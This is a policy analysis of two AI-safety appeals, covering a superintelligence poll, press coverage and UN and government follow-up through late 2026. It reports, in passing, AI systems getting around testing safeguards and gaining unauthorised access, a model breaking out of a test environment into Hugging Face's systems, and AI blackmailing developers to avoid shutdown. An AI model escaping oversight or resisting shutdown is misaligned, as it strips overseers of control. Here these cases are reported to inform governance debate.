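Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is very close to the definition in the Statement's preamble. They also read that Meta and OpenAI intend to build it, and that many researchers think it could follow within months or even weeks of AI that matches human experts. The description ended with supporters' expectations of enormous benefits and critics' warnings of extreme risks. It seems reasonably balanced, although the line about weeks may have alarmed some people.

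When asked how superhuman AI should be developed, 30% of respondents said never, and 34% said only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) and most news reports quote the combined figure of 64%. Another 16% were content for companies to develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and the pollsters classed 16% as ambiguous. FLI's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that only 5% chose "as quickly as possible". On a separate question, 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development of advanced AI.

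In the launch release, Tegmark said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5% from 100, but that 95% includes the ambiguous group, people with no opinion, and roughly 11% who would leave superintelligence to normal business. With several companies competing to build it, that last answer arguably means accepting a race.

Another result in the same poll counts against the claim more directly. Respondents also rated several approaches to AI development separately, including unrestricted development. Among those who knew least about what AI can do, 39% supported it. That group was 15% of the sample, so its supporters alone make up about 6% of all adults. These answers also need some caution, because respondents could support approaches that contradict each other. Among those who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, yet heavy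 regulation was their most popular option. The 73% may not reflect firm views either.

The poll does support the weaker claim that about two-thirds of American adults oppose building superintelligence under present conditions. It also gives a rough idea of how hard it would be to meet the Statement's second condition, public buy-in. If safety were no longer in doubt, the 34% who wanted it confirmed first might join the 16% already in favour, but that would bring support to only half of American adults.

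### How the press covered the launches

Reporters treated the Global Call as a story about scientists and the United Nations. Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced it at a high-level UN meeting, and AFP mentioned both in its headline. MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025) also emphasized the signatories' professional standing. Gizmodo was less impressed and ran the headline "AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something".

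A month later the same outlets led with celebrities. AFP's headline began with that word, and Gizmodo's was *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development*. Transformer, which covers AI policy, had led with laureates and developers in September. This time its headline was *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, and the article included a note that FLI donates to Transformer's publisher. Bloomberg Law's headline, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), still named one scientist.

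Hinton and Bengio had signed both appeals, so editors could have led with them both times. They led instead with the unlikely alliance of signatories because it was news, and FLI had evidently recruited it partly for that reason. CBS read the inclusion of Bannon and Beck as an attempt to reach Trump's political movement while his White House was trying to reduce limits on AI. Tegmark told CBS that earlier arguments had mostly been "the nerds versus the nerds" and that the criticism had gone mainstream.

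Some coverage was unclear about what the signatories wanted. SiliconANGLE reported a call to suspend work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), and Gizmodo treated AGI and superintelligence as the same thing. AFP was more careful, describing AGI as AI that only matches human abilities. A reader who missed the difference would think FLI wanted a much broader ban.

Segerie, one of the Global Call's organisers, counted 300 media mentions and wrote that this was "already pretty good, even if the policy never gets realized".

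Few articles discuss the two appeals together. AFP's October report does so only in its last paragraph, which restates the Global Call's deadline and says that FLI's letter "echoes" the one from the UN week. Most writers compared the Statement with older letters. Semafor and CBS recalled FLI's 2023 request for a pause, and SiliconANGLE recalled a letter in which AI company employees asked their employers to be more open about risks. The Center for AI Safety called the Statement's supporters the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, and compared it only with the two letters of 2023. By July 2026 the centre had also signed the Global Call.

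Asia Times also overlooked the Global Call. It described the Statement's signatories as "mostly Western public intellectuals" and contrasted their worries with Chinese discussion of AI. The description is probably fair for the Statement's prominent names, but the contrast is harder to defend because three Chinese research institutes and a leading Chinese AI company had signed the Global Call.

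## The route through governments and the United Nations

Maria Ressa announced the Global Call in a speech at the UN and asked governments to define, at the very least, what AI should never be allowed to do. The UN was a suitable place to ask because only governments can make the agreement the signatories want.

The Statement has no comparable plan. It names no addressee, forum, legal instrument or date, so a reader cannot tell whether the prohibition should come from a treaty, the US Congress or the companies themselves. Leaving these out meant that the Statement had no deadline to miss and that people who distrust the UN could sign it. But FLI then had to work out who should do what, and it did not set out detailed demands to governments of the kind described below until September 2026.

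### The organisers' plan

The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines describe several complementary steps on their site. A "coalition of the willing", perhaps drawn from countries in the G7's Hiroshima process on AI, would raise red lines in the G7, the G20 and the BRICS group. The UN's new scientific panel on AI would publish a brief on which lines are technically clear and verifiable. At the AI summit in India in February 2026, states would endorse a first set of red lines. This would turn the promises companies made in Seoul into shared thresholds that governments could write into regulation and public purchasing. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance would then hold a worldwide consultation and list red lines in the outcome document of its July meeting in Geneva. Finally, by the end of 2026, a General Assembly resolution or ministerial statement would open treaty negotiations.

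The treaty would list prohibitions and provide a way to audit compliance, and an independent body would oversee it. National governments would do most of the enforcing, by licensing advanced systems, auditing them and punishing violations. The organisers also want an international technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, to check systems from any company or country. They argue that without a treaty, companies could escape strict rules by moving to a laxer jurisdiction.

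The plan needed the states at the India summit to endorse red lines, and they do not seem to have done so. The organisers' account of events since the launch mentions a workshop they held in Delhi during the summit but no such endorsement, which they would almost certainly have reported.

The Geneva dialogue probably fell short too, since in September the organisers were still urging governments to open negotiations. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has praised the meeting mainly for its breadth. According to *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a UN News report carried by allAfrica, he said that 111 of the participating countries had never before joined any discussion of AI. That is an achievement for the UN, but it also suggests that a list of prohibitions was a lot to expect from the first meeting.

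The scientific panel has published at least one thematic brief, on 22 November, but it was about capacity-building, including the value of testing AI systems in a country's own languages.

### The treaty precedents

The organisers answer doubts about feasibility with a list of past agreements, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. Both date from the Cold War, so they show that hostile powers can agree on limits. They are weaker evidence that states will comply. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after joining it.

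The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent for verification. Its inspectors have overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. But inspectors can count shells, and a destroyed shell cannot be used again, whereas anyone who holds the weights of an AI model can copy them. Whether the model would cross a behaviour red line may also depend on a prompt that no inspector has tried.

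Now that the United States has refused to take part, two other treaties are more relevant examples. Coalitions of smaller states and civil society groups created the Mine Ban Treaty and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons without the largest military powers. The mine ban does some good wherever a country adopts it, because that country stops laying mines. The nuclear ban has not removed any warheads, because no nuclear-armed state has joined. A red line on chatbots that pose as people would work more like the mine ban, while one on loss of control would work more like the nuclear ban.

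The organisers also list the 2005 UN Declaration on Human Cloning, though it arguably suits the Statement better. It asked states to prohibit something nobody had yet done, on grounds of human dignity, which is close to what FLI wants for superintelligence. It was non-binding, and the General Assembly adopted it on a divided vote.

### The American refusals

Two days after the Global Call launched, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. At the General Assembly a year later, on 22 September 2026, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, as Aguirre noted in FLI's response to that week's events.

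The organisers' site is more hopeful than this record justifies. It lists Vice President Vance among the political leaders who have "voiced support for binding international guardrails on AI", which is hard to reconcile with his administration's position. The organisers also report that Anthropic refused in early 2026 to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. Both restrictions resemble the campaign's examples of red lines, and the government that wanted them dropped would have to sign the treaty.

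However, the refusals target global bodies and do not rule out every kind of agreement. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that AI was a major topic during Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026. Since most frontier AI developers are American or Chinese, a deal between these two countries could advance either appeal more than a UN resolution without them. But it would give other states no say, and the Global Call's organisers want every provider of advanced AI to be held to the same rules.

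The refusals do less direct damage to the Statement, because Congress could in principle ban superintelligence in the United States without a treaty. But a purely American ban would leave developers elsewhere free to continue, and opponents in Washington would certainly point this out. FLI therefore needs other governments too, though its text doesn't mention them.

### The leaders' call

On 21 September 2026, a day before the Global Call's first anniversary, a group of government leaders published their own appeal. Finland and Norway led the appeal, which begins with the benefits of AI and then describes recent cases of AI systems getting around testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorised access to real systems. The leaders write that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

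They ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

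Sources disagree about how many countries signed. The version of *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on the Finnish president's website has 22 names, representing 20 countries and the European Commission, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries plus the Commission on 22 September. Two days later FLI reported 22 countries, which may be a count of names. The civil society statement published the same day refers to "more than 27 Heads of State and Government". Late endorsements probably explain part of the increase, because the call remained open. The phrase "heads of state and government" is also slightly inaccurate, because Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed through their foreign ministers.

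The 22 names include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya. Nobody signed for the United States or China, and France, the United Kingdom, Japan and India are also missing.

For the Global Call, this was the closest yet to the "coalition of the willing" that its organisers had hoped for. The proposed institution resembles their verification body, and the mention of capability thresholds suggests that the leaders accept that some abilities should trigger a collective response. But the leaders name no thresholds and ban nothing. They call for a meeting when a threshold is crossed, without requiring developers to stop as a red line would. They also want only to "explore" the institution, which falls short of launching negotiations. They ask companies for "mandatory" testing but don't say who would require it.

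The call offers even less to supporters of the Statement. It does not mention superintelligence, and nothing in it would stop a company from trying to build it. Testing before deployment may also come too late, because a superintelligent system could be dangerous while still in the laboratory. The leaders share FLI's worry about control, and they repeat warnings from scientists and executives that development could outpace society's ability to manage the risks. An FLI supporter would see this as a reason to stop, but the leaders call for testing and coordination instead.

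### The organisers' common demand

By then, the organisers of the two appeals had moved closer together. Aguirre had backed red lines at the UN in 2025, and in March 2026 FLI endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), alongside trade unions, religious groups and other campaigners. The clauses on the campaign page *Say No To Reckless AI*, from Stop the Race to Replace Humans, repeat the Statement's prohibition and its two conditions almost word for word. The page also includes a rule that developers must not design AI systems that can "self-replicate, autonomously self-improve, resist shutdown, or control weapons of mass destruction". These limits closely match several of the Global Call's examples, so FLI had publicly supported both kinds of ban six months before the leaders' call.

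FLI also works through the UN on autonomous weapons, one of the red lines on AI use. In September 2026 it co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the UN human rights office, the International Committee of the Red Cross and The Elders, a group of former leaders. Ministers and UN officials there urged states to begin negotiations in November on a binding treaty on these weapons.

The joint statement on recursive self-improvement followed on 24 September. CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect wrote it, and by 28 September 22 organisations had signed, including those three and FLI. CHAI's director, Mark Nitzberg, signed as an individual, but CHAI is not on the list. The signatories welcome the leaders' call and invite more governments to join it. They also ask for a limit on self-improvement "until it can be done safely", which the leaders' call did not include.

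That condition closely resembles the Statement's in form. If governments read "limit" as a ban, the limit is a conditional prohibition, because it would end once self-improvement became safe. CeSIA and The Future Society have thus accepted FLI's kind of condition for the technology most likely to lead to superintelligence. But the new condition is looser. It requires neither broad scientific consensus nor public buy-in, and "limit" could also mean a cap on how much of the research AI may do.

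The Global Call's examples show what the limit would cover. The 2025 version left room for a company to approve its own work, and the 2026 signatories object that companies currently "set, measure, and judge their own limits". They want governments to turn those limits into a common threshold that independent experts verify. Those experts would judge whether the condition is met, a role the Statement assigns to no one, but governments would still have to decide where the threshold lies.

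The rest of the joint statement is about institutions. An independent authority would require developers to show that their most capable systems meet safety requirements, even when they use them only in-house. Auditors would choose their own tests and publish their findings freely. Companies would have to report and investigate serious incidents publicly, and governments would prepare an international response that includes "appropriate shutdown mechanisms". The requirement on internal use is stronger than anything in the leaders' call, and it matters most for self-improvement, because a company can use an unreleased model to build its successor. The signatories mention the Global Call's end-2026 deadline only as history. They ask governments to open negotiations on international thresholds "now", but they do not set a new deadline.

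FLI's own demands that day were harsher. Besides the licensing regime, Aguirre wanted liability for AI companies and criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm. He also asked for a halt to work on the riskiest capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement, and for countries to shut non-compliant companies out of their markets. He stated no condition for ending the halt. He wanted "every country" to act immediately, so governments would not have to wait for a treaty.

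This national route partly avoids the American refusal. A large market such as the European Union could exclude an American company whatever the US government thought of global governance, and the company would then have to comply or lose sales there. The threat of exclusion would work less well against a developer that mainly wanted to use its models internally. None of the four demands mentions superintelligence by name, though a real halt to self-improvement would probably delay it more than any of the other three.

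### The UN and Paris, September to November 2026

The clearest official support for red lines came from Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. On 7 September he told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could pose an existential risk. He called on the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains to agree on what AI must never be allowed to do. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, quotes his complaint that everyone acknowledges the need for governance, "but where is the action?" Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) adds that Türk wanted independent verification.

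Türk's choice of countries is more practical than an appeal to all UN members. A country that makes essential chips or the machines for producing them has some leverage over AI development even if it has no leading AI company. Türk also suggested that AI is "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off. This test sets a red line for behaviour, but its conclusion about power is closer to the Statement. It would apply immediately, because OpenAI confirmed in July that one of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

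Governments and companies were more cautious in the Paris declaration of 9 November. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, clearer responsibility for harm, and systems for sharing warnings about serious incidents. The declaration covers loss of control and misuse for weapons, but it contains no red lines and does not mention superintelligence. It cites the Seoul commitments and the leaders' call as groundwork, but neither of the 2025 appeals.

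Their closest equivalent to the Global Call's termination principle is a promise by developers to build mechanisms that can shut down "model operations within their control", including during training and internal use. This is useful, and it applies earlier than a rule about deployment would. But the promise does not cover a model that has copied itself elsewhere, as the campaign's example does.

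The list of signatories grew over the following weeks. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society signatories, including AI Safety Connect and Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted the next day, lists nine governments, including Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies. The Dutch version adds "verification" to the areas where participants agree results are urgent. By 23 November, President Macron of France counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed, but the United States and China do not appear in either published list.

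The long-running UN talks on autonomous weapons, the subject of one of the campaign's example red lines, suggest that an agreement on AI could take longer than the campaign wanted. The United States and Russia have both resisted a binding treaty on these weapons. The speakers at September's New York forum wanted treaty negotiations to begin in November, but Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that on 24 November Guterres was still calling on states to launch them urgently. Autonomous weapons are a fairly narrow subject with a long diplomatic history, whereas the Global Call's organisers had allowed 15 months for an agreement on AI as a whole.

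On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI at that year's General Assembly, up from three in 2017. At the summit, Guterres asked states to begin discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models. He also said that AI models cannot evolve faster than people's capacity to control their safety. Taken literally, that principle would support something like FLI's first condition, but the proposed framework includes no ban.

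Many participants had other priorities. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the summit's Call to Action urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley wanted small states to have a "kill switch" to cut off a foreign company's models in an emergency. This would protect a country that buys AI services, but it would not stop the developer from running the model elsewhere. Macron proposed making acceptance of the Paris principles a condition of market access. In September, Aguirre had also proposed denying market access, but for breaking stricter rules.

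Guterres wants the framework within a year, which means late 2027. Even if governments keep to that timetable, they will finish almost a year after the Global Call's deadline, and the framework may contain no red lines. In a speech to the Security Council on 24 November, according to Xinhua, Guterres was still urging states to agree on "common baselines" for frontier AI. With five weeks left before the deadline, states could not realistically reach a full agreement with enforcement. The organisers' lesser goal, a resolution or ministerial statement to open negotiations, was still possible in theory. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to take up the proposal.
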